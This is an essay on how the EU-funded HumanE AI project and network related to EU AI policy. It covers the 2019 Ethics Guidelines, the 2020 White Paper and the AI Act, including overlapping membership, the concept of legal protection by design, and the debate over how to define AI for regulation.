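# HumanE AI Net and EU AI policy: the expert group, the White Paper and the AI Act

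## The EU expert group on AI and the HumanE AI project, 2018–2019

HumanE AI Net was a network of European research centres, universities and companies that worked from 2020 to 2024 on "human-centric" artificial intelligence, meaning AI that serves people and respects their rights. The European Union funded the network, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) coordinated it under the computer scientist Paul Lukowicz. The network brought AI laboratories together with specialists in human-computer interaction, cognitive science, social science and complexity science, according to *Making artificial intelligence human-centric*, its entry in CORDIS, the EU database of research projects.

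Published counts of the partners differ. CORDIS lists 59 participants, whereas DFKI's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023) gives 53 institutions from 20 countries. The CORDIS figure includes six third parties, which are bodies with a legal tie to a partner that worked on the project without signing the grant agreement, but leaves out DFKI itself. Correcting for both gives 54. The University of Bologna's *HumanE-AI-Net* lists 52 partners besides DFKI, or 53 in all. Apart from the third parties, the only CORDIS participant missing from Bologna's list is the last one, which has a London address and probably joined late. Fifty-three is therefore the better figure for the consortium's size. Bologna's partners come from 21 countries, counting Turkey, and idw's launch announcement, *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020), also gives 21.

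According to CORDIS, the grant ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, and the EU paid €11,996,875 of a total cost of about €12.1 million. Umeå University's *HumaneAI-Net* gives the project's dates as January 2020 to December 2023, but idw's announcement of October 2020 also gives a start in early September.

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which are not legally binding, in April 2019. The Commission published a White Paper on AI funding and regulation in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The expert group's mandate ended in July 2020 (European Commission), before HumanE AI Net existed. Any link between the group and the network must therefore be through individuals or through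 HumanE AI, the small preparatory project that preceded the network.

### The Commission's expert group

The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 had three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. The expert group came under the third aim but contributed to all three. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest account of the group's work. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, had coordinated the group at the Commission, so she writes as an insider and partly in defence of its work.

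The European Commission began recruiting members for the expert group before it published its AI strategy. Its *Call for applications for the selection of members* set a deadline of 9 April 2018 and foresaw up to 30 members. Some would sit in a personal capacity, with a duty to act independently and in the public interest, some would represent an interest common to several stakeholders, and others would be organisations, which would send a representative. A professor with a personal seat therefore did not speak for the university, which matters when comparing the group with a research consortium. Applicants needed proven competence in AI or a related field such as law, ethics, psychology or economics, and those applying in a personal capacity had to declare their interests.

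The Commission received about 500 applications, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation that won a seat. The Commission appointed 52 experts, 30 men and 22 women, well over the number it had planned. They received travel expenses but no pay. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group.

Under its rules, the group was to adopt its reports by consensus and vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Smuha argues that these rules kept any one camp from imposing its views. The balance of seats was nevertheless contentious from the start. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, told the European Parliament that the final group of 50 had 23 members from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the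 European Commission*, 2022). Industry did not have a majority, but it had almost four times as many seats as civil society.

### From fundamental rights to seven requirements

The experts had nine months to prepare the Guidelines and met nine times in person. They published a draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments over six weeks, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

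The Guidelines' central term is "Trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The draft had only two components because it combined respect for law with respect for ethical principles. Many commenters objected that this blurred the line between companies' legal and ethical obligations. The group asked a small legal task force to address the problem. The task force separated law from ethics and restated that the Guidelines do not replace present or future regulation.

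The argument then goes from the abstract to the concrete. The experts started from fundamental rights, as found in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in international human rights law. From those rights they drew four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. A software team cannot do much with a principle at that level, so the second chapter derives seven requirements:

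- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety, which includes resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reproducibility;
- privacy and data governance, including the quality of data and access to it;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including accessibility and the avoidance of unfair bias;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability, including audits, the reporting of negative effects, and redress.

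A third chapter breaks each requirement into questions for the people who build or use a system. The principle of explicability, for example, becomes the requirement of transparency, which covers traceability, explainability and communication. The assessment list turns these into questions that a developer can answer about a particular product. The group had wanted to try the list on a few real cases before releasing it but ran out of time, so it published a pilot version and presented the final one in July 2020.

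Requirements can conflict. More data, for example, may make a system more accurate but less private. After comments on the draft, the experts added a section on trade-offs. They wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The members never agreed on whether the risks should include artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to learn any intellectual task that a human can. Smuha reports that they argued about it until the last hour of the last meeting. The disagreement was not between industry on one side and civil society on the other.

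### The second report and the charge of ethics washing

The group's original task was to produce the Guidelines and the European Commission's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The experts wrote the recommendations for EU institutions and national governments and delivered them on 26 June 2019. Much of the document deals with research, skills and investment, but in a section on regulation the experts asked the EU to consider binding requirements for traceability, auditability and pre-deployment oversight of AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives.

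*Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, whose co-founder Catelijne Muller sat on the expert group, lists among the group's recommendations a risk-based approach to new AI rules, a precautionary approach for especially risky systems, a review of existing EU law, and a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. The experts wanted "risk classes", so that stricter rules would apply to more dangerous systems. The later AI Act has a similar outline. *An EU Approach to AI*, from the Irish policy institute IIEA, notes that the experts also warned against excessive regulation.

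By then the group was already accused of "ethics washing", the use of voluntary ethics as a substitute for binding rules. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, made the charge in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He wrote that he had worked on a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing the phrase. The published text uses "critical concerns" instead. He still thought the document was the best of its kind in the world.

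Gry Hasselbalch, another member of the expert group and a co-founder of the Danish organisation DataEthics, confirms parts of this account. In *A human centric approach to AI*, written on the day of the launch, she recalls that the group had discussed red lines from the outset and admits that the final text treats them "in very general terms". She also describes clashes over the balance between risks and opportunities, though she finds the usual picture of industry against civil society too simple. She judged the outcome more kindly than Metzinger did, and considered it an achievement that all these interests had agreed to put the human being at the centre.

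The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was also a member of the expert group, accepted the Guidelines but wanted legislation. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Hidvegi and Daniel Leufer of Access Now welcomed the Guidelines' basis in fundamental rights, because principles built on enforceable rights are easier to turn into regulation later. They objected that the group had too many business representatives and that the Guidelines listed lawfulness as a component of Trustworthy AI but contained almost nothing about it. They called for red lines, enforcement, and a map of the laws that already apply to AI and the gaps between them. The second report addressed some of these points, but Access Now was not satisfied and said that Europe needed safeguards rather than more use of AI in every sector.

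Smuha replies that critics were blaming the experts for their instructions. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law. Existing EU regulation still applied to AI, nobody had declared a pause on new rules, and Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had already promised legislation within her first 100 days. Smuha adds that all the members, including Metzinger, signed the Guidelines without using their right to dissent.

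The reply to the charge that ethics served to keep regulation away is well supported. The same experts recommended binding rules less than three months later, and the European Commission proposed them in 2021. The Commission has also described the seven requirements as guiding its legislative steps on AI. This does not answer Metzinger's narrower complaint, because a document can be a first step towards law and still lose its firmest sentences during drafting, and the need for consensus among 52 people makes that likely.

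### The HumanE AI project

While the experts were finishing the Guidelines, DFKI was starting a project that used similar terms. DFKI's press release *HumanE AI* (11 March 2019) announced that the Commission had chosen the proposal from 33 applications for a one-year grant of about €1 million. The project had 35 partners from 17 countries, including four large industrial companies, according to CORDIS's *Europe’s humane vision for artificial intelligence*.

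The grant was meant to prepare a Future and Emerging Technologies (FET) Flagship, the EU's largest type of research programme. Forskning.fi's *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans* lists the call as "Preparatory Actions for new FET Flagships". The earlier Flagships, on graphene and on the human brain, had planned budgets of around €1 billion over ten years. DFKI likewise described a continent-wide effort lasting a decade. The network followed in 2020, with €12 million from a different part of the EU research budget.

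The partners received small amounts of preparatory funding. TU Wien got €21,500, the University of Copenhagen €13,500 and TU Berlin €7,500, enough for meetings and some staff time. The main product was a research plan dated 20 November 2019.

The project's sponsors presented it as a complement to EU policy. Its grant description says that the project's vision fits the Commission's AI strategy but "cannot be achieved by legislation or political directives alone", because helping people to understand what an AI system does is also an unsolved scientific problem. However, the project had little time to shape the Guidelines. Its grant began on 1 March 2019, according to CEU, one of the partners. By then the draft Guidelines had been public for ten weeks, and the experts held their last meeting before adoption on 18 and 19 March. The second report did fall within the project's first months.

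### Who belonged to both

The Guidelines list the group's members, several of whom worked for institutions that also appear on the partner lists. This is weak evidence that they took part in the project, because a university has thousands of staff and a consortium usually involves one or two departments. The table therefore separates members with a documented role in the project from those known only to have worked for a partner institution.

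| Name | Institution | Role in the expert group | Role in the 2019 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raja Chatila | Sorbonne University | Member | Contributor to the research plan |
| Barry O'Sullivan | University College Cork | Vice-chair | Contributor to the research plan |
| Philipp Slusallek | DFKI | Member | Contact person, alongside Lukowicz |
| Virginia Dignum | TU Delft, then Umeå University | Member | Co-author of a paper credited to the project |
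| Sabine Köszegi | TU Wien | Member | No recorded role; employer was a partner |
| Aimee van Wynsberghe | TU Delft | Member | No recorded role; employer was a partner |
| Markus Noga | SAP | Member | No recorded role; SAP joined only in 2020 |

The evidence is strongest for Chatila and O'Sullivan. *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019) lists both among its 14 contributors. O'Sullivan was also the expert group's vice-chair, as he mentioned in a message that Silicon Republic (2019) reproduced when the Guidelines came out. DFKI's press release lists Slusallek as one of two contacts, which suggests he helped organise the project, though he is not among the plan's contributors.

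Dignum was at Delft when the Commission appointed her to the expert group, as TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018) reported, and she later moved to Umeå. The research plan cites her work on responsible AI but does not list her as a contributor. CORDIS lists under the project a 2020 paper on COVID-19 data that she wrote with Lukowicz and more than twenty others, but this is weak evidence that she worked on the project itself. She did work on its successor, HumanE AI Net, where she led the work package on AI ethics and responsible AI, according to Umeå University.

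For Köszegi, van Wynsberghe and Noga, the only link between the two lists is each person's employer. TU Wien's *HumanE AI Network* shows that the university took part in the later network through its research unit for knowledge-based systems, while Köszegi's field is work and organisation. Delft's contributors to the 2019 plan were Catholijn Jonker and Jeroen van den Hoven. The same caution applies to Hasselbalch, who had a post at the University of Copenhagen, and to the members from Airbus and Fraunhofer, both of which joined in 2020.

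Van den Hoven, a philosopher of technology, sat on the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an older body, separate from the expert group, that advises the Commission on ethical questions across all of science. That group issued a statement on AI and robotics in March 2018, and one of its representatives presented it at the expert group's first meeting that June. Smuha calls the statement the experts' first theoretical input. Van den Hoven, who later contributed to HumanE AI, had thus belonged to a body whose ideas went into the Guidelines at the start, about eight months before the project had its grant.

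## What the network meant by human-centric AI, and the 2020 White Paper

HumanE AI and the expert group had members in common but meant slightly different things by "human-centric". HumanE AI's research plan of November 2019 and the description of HumanE AI Net's grant both use the term in a technical sense and a rights sense. In the technical sense, a human-centric system perceives people, understands what they are doing and works with them. In the rights sense, it stays within limits that people's rights impose.

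### Five research areas

Crowley and Lukowicz divide the research plan into five areas:

- **Human-in-the-loop learning, reasoning and planning.** People should be able to follow a system's reasoning while it works, and to guide and correct it. A user might tell the system why a result is wrong, and the system would learn from the reason.
- **Multimodal perception and modelling.** Systems should interpret people's actions, attention and emotions from cues such as posture, voice, heart rate and tiny facial movements.
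- **Human-AI interaction and collaboration.** A person and a system should each be able to take the other's perspective, and should sometimes stop to ask whether they are doing the right thing.
- **Societal AI.** Researchers should study what happens when many people and AI systems interact. Car navigation is one example: each route makes sense for the individual driver, but together the recommendations can jam the side streets.
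- **Ethics, law and responsible AI.** People should be able to contest decisions that affect them, and whoever puts a system on the market should be liable for it.

The areas on learning, perception and collaboration use "human-centric" in the technical sense, and they fill more than half of the 19 pages on research challenges. Ethics and law mostly use the rights sense and get about five pages. Societal AI uses both senses, because the plan treats echo chambers and inequality as phenomena to model and as harms to prevent.

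The grant description in CORDIS has a similar balance. The network's "core challenge" is to develop robust, trustworthy AI that can "understand" people, adapt to complex real-world environments and behave appropriately in social settings. Rights appear as conditions on that aim: the systems should respect human autonomy and follow European ethical, legal and political norms. The description mentions neither fundamental rights nor the Ethics Guidelines.

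The expert group, which started from fundamental rights, used the term mainly in the rights sense. Crowley and Lukowicz try to combine the two senses by making values a subject of research. They write that compliance with European values should be "a core research problem, and not simply a boundary condition".

The two senses can still conflict, most clearly in emotion recognition. A system that detects a user's confusion and gives a clearer explanation is human-centric in the technical sense. A welfare office could use the same ability to judge whether an applicant is lying. In *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a position paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Chander (2020) asked the EU to ban AI that claims to assess people's emotions in the delivery of essential services. The plan's section on ethics and law does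 not discuss emotion data.

### The plan and the seven requirements

That section, numbered 3.5, covers most of the ground of the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines. The table compares them one by one.

| Requirement | Closest match in section 3.5 | Missing from section 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | "Meaningful human control"; responsibility stays with people and companies | Nothing major |
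| Robustness and safety | Robust design, formal verification, monitoring | Fallback plans, reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy by design, limits on the purposes of data use, withdrawal of consent | Data quality, apart from bias |
| Transparency | Explanations that a decision-maker can use | Traceability |
| Diversity and fairness | Tools to discover discrimination and segregation; participation of those affected | Accessibility |
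| Societal and environmental well-being | The same phrase, once; section 3.4 covers social effects | Research on environmental effects |
| Accountability | Audits, liability, ways to contest decisions | Reporting of negative effects |

The match is closest for human oversight and accountability, and weakest for the environment. However, the plan never names the Guidelines in its text or bibliography. The closest it comes is a research goal of compliance with "guidelines for ethical AI".

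Crowley and Lukowicz probably still knew the list. They ask for meaningful human control and then, in a single sentence, for privacy, diversity, the avoidance of discrimination and bias, and "societal and environmental well-being". The last phrase is the name of the sixth requirement, and the items follow the order of the Guidelines. Two contributors to the plan, Chatila and O'Sullivan, were also members of the expert group. The citation may be missing simply because the plan cites almost nothing but scientific papers and books. For ideas about human-centric AI, the plan credits a working group in AI4EU, an EU-funded project that was building a shared platform for AI research.

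In the plan's discussion of transparency, Crowley and Lukowicz write that organisations should not use predictive tools for high-stakes decisions if the tools cannot explain their predictions. In support, they cite three provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, on what organisations must tell people about automated decisions.

The last of the plan's seven goals for the life cycle of AI systems is to develop "feedback methods" for informing policy-makers and regulators about what current rules and practices lack. This is the closest the plan comes to a role in lawmaking. It names no regulator or channel for the feedback, and none of the three results it promises for the legal research is a report to policy-makers.

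### Legal protection by design

The plan's most distinctive legal idea is "legal protection by design", which means building AI systems so that people can exercise and enforce their legal rights against them. For example, someone may have a right to contest an automated decision, but they cannot do so unless they know that a machine made the decision and on what grounds.

Crowley and Lukowicz describe two levels. The first is the rule of law in general, with its checks and balances. Early technical choices, such as research design, core code and interfaces, determine what developers, manufacturers, sellers, service providers and end users can later do. Designers should make these choices so that each party has some freedom, proper limits and responsibility for its actions.

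The second level is specific law already in force, such as the GDPR, non-discrimination law and labour law. Here developers translate a concrete legal rule into technical requirements. The plan's example is the right to withdraw consent as easily as one gave it.

If a health app lets a user agree to share data with one tap, withdrawing consent should also take one tap, on a screen that is just as easy to find. The system must also record which data it shares on the basis of consent and who receives them, and it must stop sharing when the user withdraws. If the engineers did not plan for this, the data may already be where nobody can trace them. The specific rule therefore depends on choices made at the first level.

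Ethics by design, which the plan also supports, tries to build moral values into AI systems. Legal protection by design takes its norms from democratic legislation rather than developers' own ethical views, and those norms are enforceable. The law binds both a company that might offer easy withdrawal out of principle and a competitor that hides the button. Crowley and Lukowicz add that law should prevent the market from driving out those who act ethically. They cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt on the difference between law and ethics.

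The plan also distinguishes legal protection by design from automated compliance, which it calls "compliance by design" or "techno-regulation". Automated compliance turns a legal duty into a technical measure that the software enforces. The health app might, for instance, decide that a withdrawal was invalid and reject it without giving a reason. It would be applying a rule, but the user could not argue about what the rule means. Legal protection by design requires systems to be transparent and open to challenge, so that people are also protected against automated compliance.

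This second distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Translating a right into a specification, as the plan calls for, also turns law into a technical measure. The plan offers no test of whether a person can still contest the result, which is what matters. It does promise case studies, a list of design principles and an assessment of how those principles affect human-machine interface design.

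HumanE AI Net adopted the idea. In its description of itself on a TU Wien page, the network promised a report on design principles grounded in the law of the EU and of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It also mentioned tutorials on EU law for developers.

### The statement on regulation and innovation

A "key message" on the same page seems to point in another direction. In it, the network says its vision cannot come about "through regulation that hinders innovation" and must instead be "a motor of innovation" for European researchers. The CORDIS grant description does not include this message. The network's page announces a tutorial for autumn 2022, so the network was still using this wording after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

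Taken literally, the sentence rejects only regulation that hinders innovation and is compatible with regulation that encourages it. This fits how the project's leaders presented human-centric AI elsewhere. In DFKI's *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, Lukowicz said it would bring "a manifold return on investment" for Europe's economy and society. The preparatory project's milder statement that legislation "alone" could not achieve its vision also allowed for a role for law.

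The statement is only partly compatible with enforceable rights. A rule that binds every company can help innovators who respect rights, as the plan argues, but enforcing a right will sometimes stop a product. The plan's own position on unexplained predictions would keep some tools out of courts, hospitals and recruitment, whatever their commercial promise. The network gives no way to tell a rule that hinders innovation from one that properly blocks a harmful use. Its statement also does not say whether innovation or rights should prevail when they conflict, so opponents of strict regulation could have quoted it as easily as supporters.

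### The White Paper's two ecosystems

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. It organised the paper around an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning investment in AI and its adoption, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning regulation.

The plans for excellence covered cooperation with member states, research, skills, small companies, partnerships with industry, and the use of AI by public authorities. The Commission wanted testing facilities, at least one innovation hub highly specialised in AI in each country, and a "lighthouse" research centre to attract leading scientists. Networks of research centres such as HumanE AI Net belonged to this half of the policy.

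Under "trust", the Commission set out options for a law that would concentrate on high-risk uses. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights organisation, explained in its response that an application would be high-risk if it met two conditions. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, and the particular use had to be likely to create such risks. Healthcare might meet the first condition, but a hospital's appointment system would normally fail the second. As exceptions, the Commission would always treat recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, as high-risk.

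The Commission drew on the expert group's seven voluntary requirements for the legal duties it proposed for high-risk systems. Human oversight, robustness and accuracy carried over almost unchanged. Data governance became rules on training data and record-keeping, and transparency became a duty to provide information about a system's purpose and nature. Fairness was addressed partly through the rules on training data. Societal and environmental well-being did not become a separate duty. Providers of other systems could apply for a voluntary quality label.

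Critics concentrated on the high-risk test. EDRi's *Public consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), a guide for respondents, called the division into high and low risk over-simplified and argued that the effect on people should matter more than the sector. Homo Digitalis wanted to add a Council of Europe criterion, under which a system can also be high-risk because people have no alternative to it. A list of sectors would have helped companies know whether the law applied to them, but it could have left out harmful uses in other sectors.

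### Whether the White Paper could have shaped the network

The White Paper came too late to shape the call that funded HumanE AI Net. The call opened on 9 July 2019 and closed on 13 November 2019, according to Commission official Huet's presentation *ROBOTICS & AI in H2020* and the French Ministry of Education's *Programme de travail ICT 2018-2020 intégrant les appels 2019/2020*. The consortium had therefore submitted its proposal more than three months before the Commission published the White Paper.

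The common vocabulary has an older source. According to CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, which reproduces the call, the funding followed from the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018. The Commission hoped the networks would contribute to "ethical and trustworthy" AI as the trademark of AI "made in Europe". In the call, it also used "human-centered AI" as a technical label for research on perceiving and interacting with people. Applicants who put perception and collaboration at the centre of human-centric AI therefore used the term as the Commission did.

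The Ethics Guidelines, by contrast, came out three months before the call opened. They could have influenced its language, though the call does not name them.

The research plan and the funding proposal were probably closely related. Crowley finished the plan a week after the call closed, and one passage still refers to "this proposal". The Commission had suggested up to €12 million for each network, and HumanE AI Net received almost exactly that.

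### The consultation and the word "trustworthy"

The public consultation on the White Paper closed on 14 June 2020, according to *European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the ICO, the British data protection regulator. HumanE AI, HumanE AI Net and partners speaking for either have no known response, though individual partners may have responded for themselves.

Timing is the likeliest explanation. The research plan dates the preparatory project from January to December 2019. Even if it started in March, as CEU reported, its year would have ended in February 2020. The new grant began eleven weeks after the consultation closed, and between the two projects the consortium had no running grant to pay for a joint response.

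The closest thing to a response from the network came from CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories of which DFKI was a founding member. CLAIRE "largely endorses" the Commission's plans, according to AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020), and it saw particular promise in the lighthouse centre. It had welcomed the White Paper the day after it was published, saying in DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world’s largest network for artificial intelligence research* (2020) that the Commission had adopted all key parts of CLAIRE's vision for excellence. CLAIRE was a separate organisation, so its response is not evidence of the network's position.

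Research consortia could take part, as SHERPA, another EU-funded project, did. It studied the ethical and human rights aspects of AI and had an active grant, so it was better placed to respond than HumanE AI Net. It answered the questionnaire on 12 June and added eight recommendations two days later in its *Supplemental Feedback to the European Commission on its White Paper* (2020). These included a complaints system for people harmed by AI, a strong central body to coordinate national regulators, and "AI protection officers" inside companies, modelled on the data protection officers that the GDPR already required. SHERPA also doubted that the high-risk test would catch unforeseen effects, and suggested basic compulsory requirements for all applications not classed as high-risk.

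SHERPA's first recommendation was to make protection from harm the main aim and to be careful with the word "trust", because developers and ethicists mean different things by it. In HumanE AI's research plan, for example, Crowley and Lukowicz use "trustworthiness" in two ways, and neither is what the expert group meant by "trustworthy". In one place it refers to the technical details that a decision-maker can safely ignore, and in another to a quality that AI agents should estimate in the members of a group.

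European Digital Rights (EDRi) had a more political objection. Its *Can the EU make AI “trustworthy”?* (2020) answered "No – but they can make it just", and argued that AI could not be trustworthy without bans on unacceptable uses, democratic oversight and regulation based on fundamental rights. EDRi also gave "human-centric" its own meaning, that safety, equality, privacy and rights should decide whether the EU promotes AI at all, whereas the White Paper started from AI's economic benefits.

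Homo Digitalis, a member of EDRi, wanted the Commission to drop the word "trustworthy" altogether. It compared AI with elevators, arguing that people ride in them because the law requires certification, inspections and maintenance, not because they have faith in hydraulics. The comparison is a good argument for putting enforcement before slogans, but a weaker one against the word, since an inspection certificate shows that people can rely on the elevator.

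EDRi's proposals would also have directly affected networks like HumanE AI Net. In *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), its answers to the questionnaire, EDRi rated the importance of networking existing research centres at four out of five, but that of public-private partnerships for industrial research at only one. It also asked that EU-funded research follow the expert group's Ethics Guidelines. That would have made the guidelines, which HumanE AI's research plan never names, a condition of the network's funding.

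## The network and the AI Act proposal, 2021–2022

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, when HumanE AI Net was almost eight months old. The proposal dropped the White Paper's two-part test of sector and use, and set different rules for different practices and uses.

The Commission proposed banning four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, police use of live biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places. High-risk systems included safety components of products that EU law already regulated, such as toys and medical devices, and systems for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment. They would be legal if they met requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The proposal also set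 transparency duties for chatbots and other systems that deal with people directly, emotion recognition, systems that sort people by biometric traits, and deepfakes.

The proposal placed most duties on "providers", the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. "Users" also had some duties, but the term meant organisations such as hospitals and police forces, not patients or suspects.

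The next day, the network took part in a public event on AI policy. AIhub's *European Vision for AI 2021* (2021) describes a morning session that the coordination project VISION organised with HumanE AI Net and three sister networks. Representatives of the Commission and the European Parliament spoke, and much of the discussion was about the new proposal.

### The panel of June 2021

Six weeks later, on 3 June 2021, the network held a two-hour panel on how to define AI for regulatory and policy purposes, titled "Regulation: What we need to talk about when we talk about AI". The only speaker known for certain is Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. Škraba (2021) advertised his participation on the institute's website in *Project announcement Humane AI Net*.

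Eva Kaili, then a Greek member of the European Parliament, probably joined the same panel. The network's own summary in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists a panel on AI regulation with Kaili among the events of its first 18 months, which ended in February 2022. The summary doesn't date the panel, but the June panel is the only one on regulation known from those months. It reports total attendance of well over 1,000 across the series of events but no conclusions from the panel. The summary is therefore evidence that the network had contact with a legislator, but it doesn't show that she took up any advice.

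### Tutorials for developers

The network also made tutorials to teach developers about EU law. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), wrote them. The 2019 research plan cites her work on law and ethics. She had a formal role in the network as VUB's "administrative promotor" throughout the grant, according to the university's research page for *The disconnect between upstream automation and legal protection*.

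The first tutorial, in autumn 2020, was about legal protection by design and data protection law, but it also covered liability. In the slides *Private Law Liability in the IoT*, Hildebrandt (2020) explained who pays when connected devices cause harm. Someone who sues for compensation normally has to prove damage, a wrongful act, and a causal link between them, but someone who seeks an injunction, a court order to stop unlawful behaviour, does not have to prove damage.

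Hildebrandt considered injunctions far more effective for security problems, because they can force a company to change its policy. They are not easy to win, however. She gave the example of a Dutch consumer organisation that asked a court to make Samsung provide security updates for longer. It lost because the court found too little evidence that Samsung had violated its duty of care.

The second tutorial, *Tutorial 2021 AI Act* (Hildebrandt, 2021), consists of slides with audio. It covers the Commission's original proposal but not the later amendments. The host site has apparently swapped the two tutorials' descriptions, since the page for *Tutorial 2020 Legal Protection by Design* describes the AI Act tutorial.

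The network planned a third tutorial, on the AI Liability Directive, for autumn 2022. The Commission proposed the directive that September (Hacker, 2022, *The European AI Liability Directives*), but no slides or recording of the tutorial are known. It is also unclear whether the network finished its report on design principles, which its descriptions mention only as a future result. The report was meant to set out the legal roles of everyone involved, from chip makers to the people a system targets, and to explain basic legal terms. It was also meant to turn the rule of law into principles for designers, such as transparency, accountability and the ability to contest a decision.

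### What counts as AI

Two researchers at partner institutions disagreed on the June panel's question, though neither mentions the other. Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, who led the network's work on AI ethics, criticised the Commission's definition of AI, while Hildebrandt defended it.

The 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique from an annex and that produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical, search and optimisation methods.

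In *What we need to talk about when we talk about AI*, an undated essay from after April 2021 with almost the same title as the panel, Dignum objected to the list. She thought organisations would evade the law by classifying their applications differently. She also thought the list covered too much, since plenty of software uses statistics without being AI.

She wanted regulation to focus on outcomes instead, because the method a system uses does not matter if it wrongly identifies someone or denies them access to resources. She also wanted rules to cover the data, processes and conditions behind a system, including its environmental impact. She supported the Commission's risk-based approach but wanted legislators to first establish what existing law covered.

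Hildebrandt defended the definition in September 2021, in slides for a conference of TAILOR, one of the sister networks. The slides, *AI Act and TAILORed AI-systems* (2021), are on the website of CoHuBiCoL, her research project on computational law. She argued that the definition was broad so that it would give "effective and practical protection", and that it did not have to establish what AI truly is. She thought the debate should be about how much protection each kind of system requires.

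Dignum's worry about evasion is not very convincing against a list this long, since a company that renamed its product would still be using statistics or machine learning. Her point about overreach is correct, but it matters less than it seems, because a simple sales forecast would have counted as AI and still faced no requirements. The law could not rely on an outcome test, because the Commission wanted providers to check systems before selling them, when there are no outcomes yet.

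Hildebrandt's broad definition also had a drawback, which follows from one of her own warnings. The proposal aimed at maximum harmonisation, so member states could not add stricter rules on matters it covered. An AI system that was neither prohibited nor high-risk would then be almost unregulated, and national parliaments might be unable to fill the gap. They could still regulate software outside the definition. A broad definition therefore protects more people only if the high-risk list is also well chosen.

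The final law's definition of AI does not list techniques. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Dignum had also described AI in terms of autonomy and adaptability, though these were common terms in the field. The definition still depends on how software works rather than on what it does to people, so it does not adopt her main proposal. It is also narrower than the one Hildebrandt defended. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people.

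In February 2025, the European Commission explained the definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The guidelines exclude some simple software, such as basic data processing and forecasts that merely use an average. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and calls for assessing each system's specific characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

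In 1986 Dignum built an expert system to determine who was eligible for social housing. The 2021 annex covered expert systems by name. Under the final definition, such a system counts as AI if it draws inferences from knowledge supplied by experts, but not if it only executes fixed rules. A family wrongly refused a home is equally badly off either way, which supports Dignum's argument for looking at outcomes and Hildebrandt's for a broad definition.

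### From seven requirements to legal duties

Hildebrandt's larger argument at the TAILOR conference was that the expert group's seven requirements become real only when they are legal obligations with legal effect, according to a notice from LSTS, her research group at VUB. She also regarded many of the proposed duties as prime examples of legal protection by design.

Her slides match each requirement with articles of the proposal. Human oversight and data governance each have their own article. Robustness and safety correspond to the articles on risk management, accuracy and quality management. Transparency corresponds to those on documentation, record-keeping and information for users. Fairness has no separate article and depends on checks for bias in the data and on safeguards against feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased results. Accountability relies on conformity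 assessments and on fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. She found only voluntary codes of conduct for societal and environmental well-being, so by her own argument that requirement had not yet become real.

Moraes (2026) develops the argument in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, saying that when two ethical principles conflict, such as privacy and fairness, nobody has the final authority to settle the conflict, whereas a court can settle what a legal rule means. Moraes works at VUB and builds on Hildebrandt's theory, so the paper is not independent support for it.

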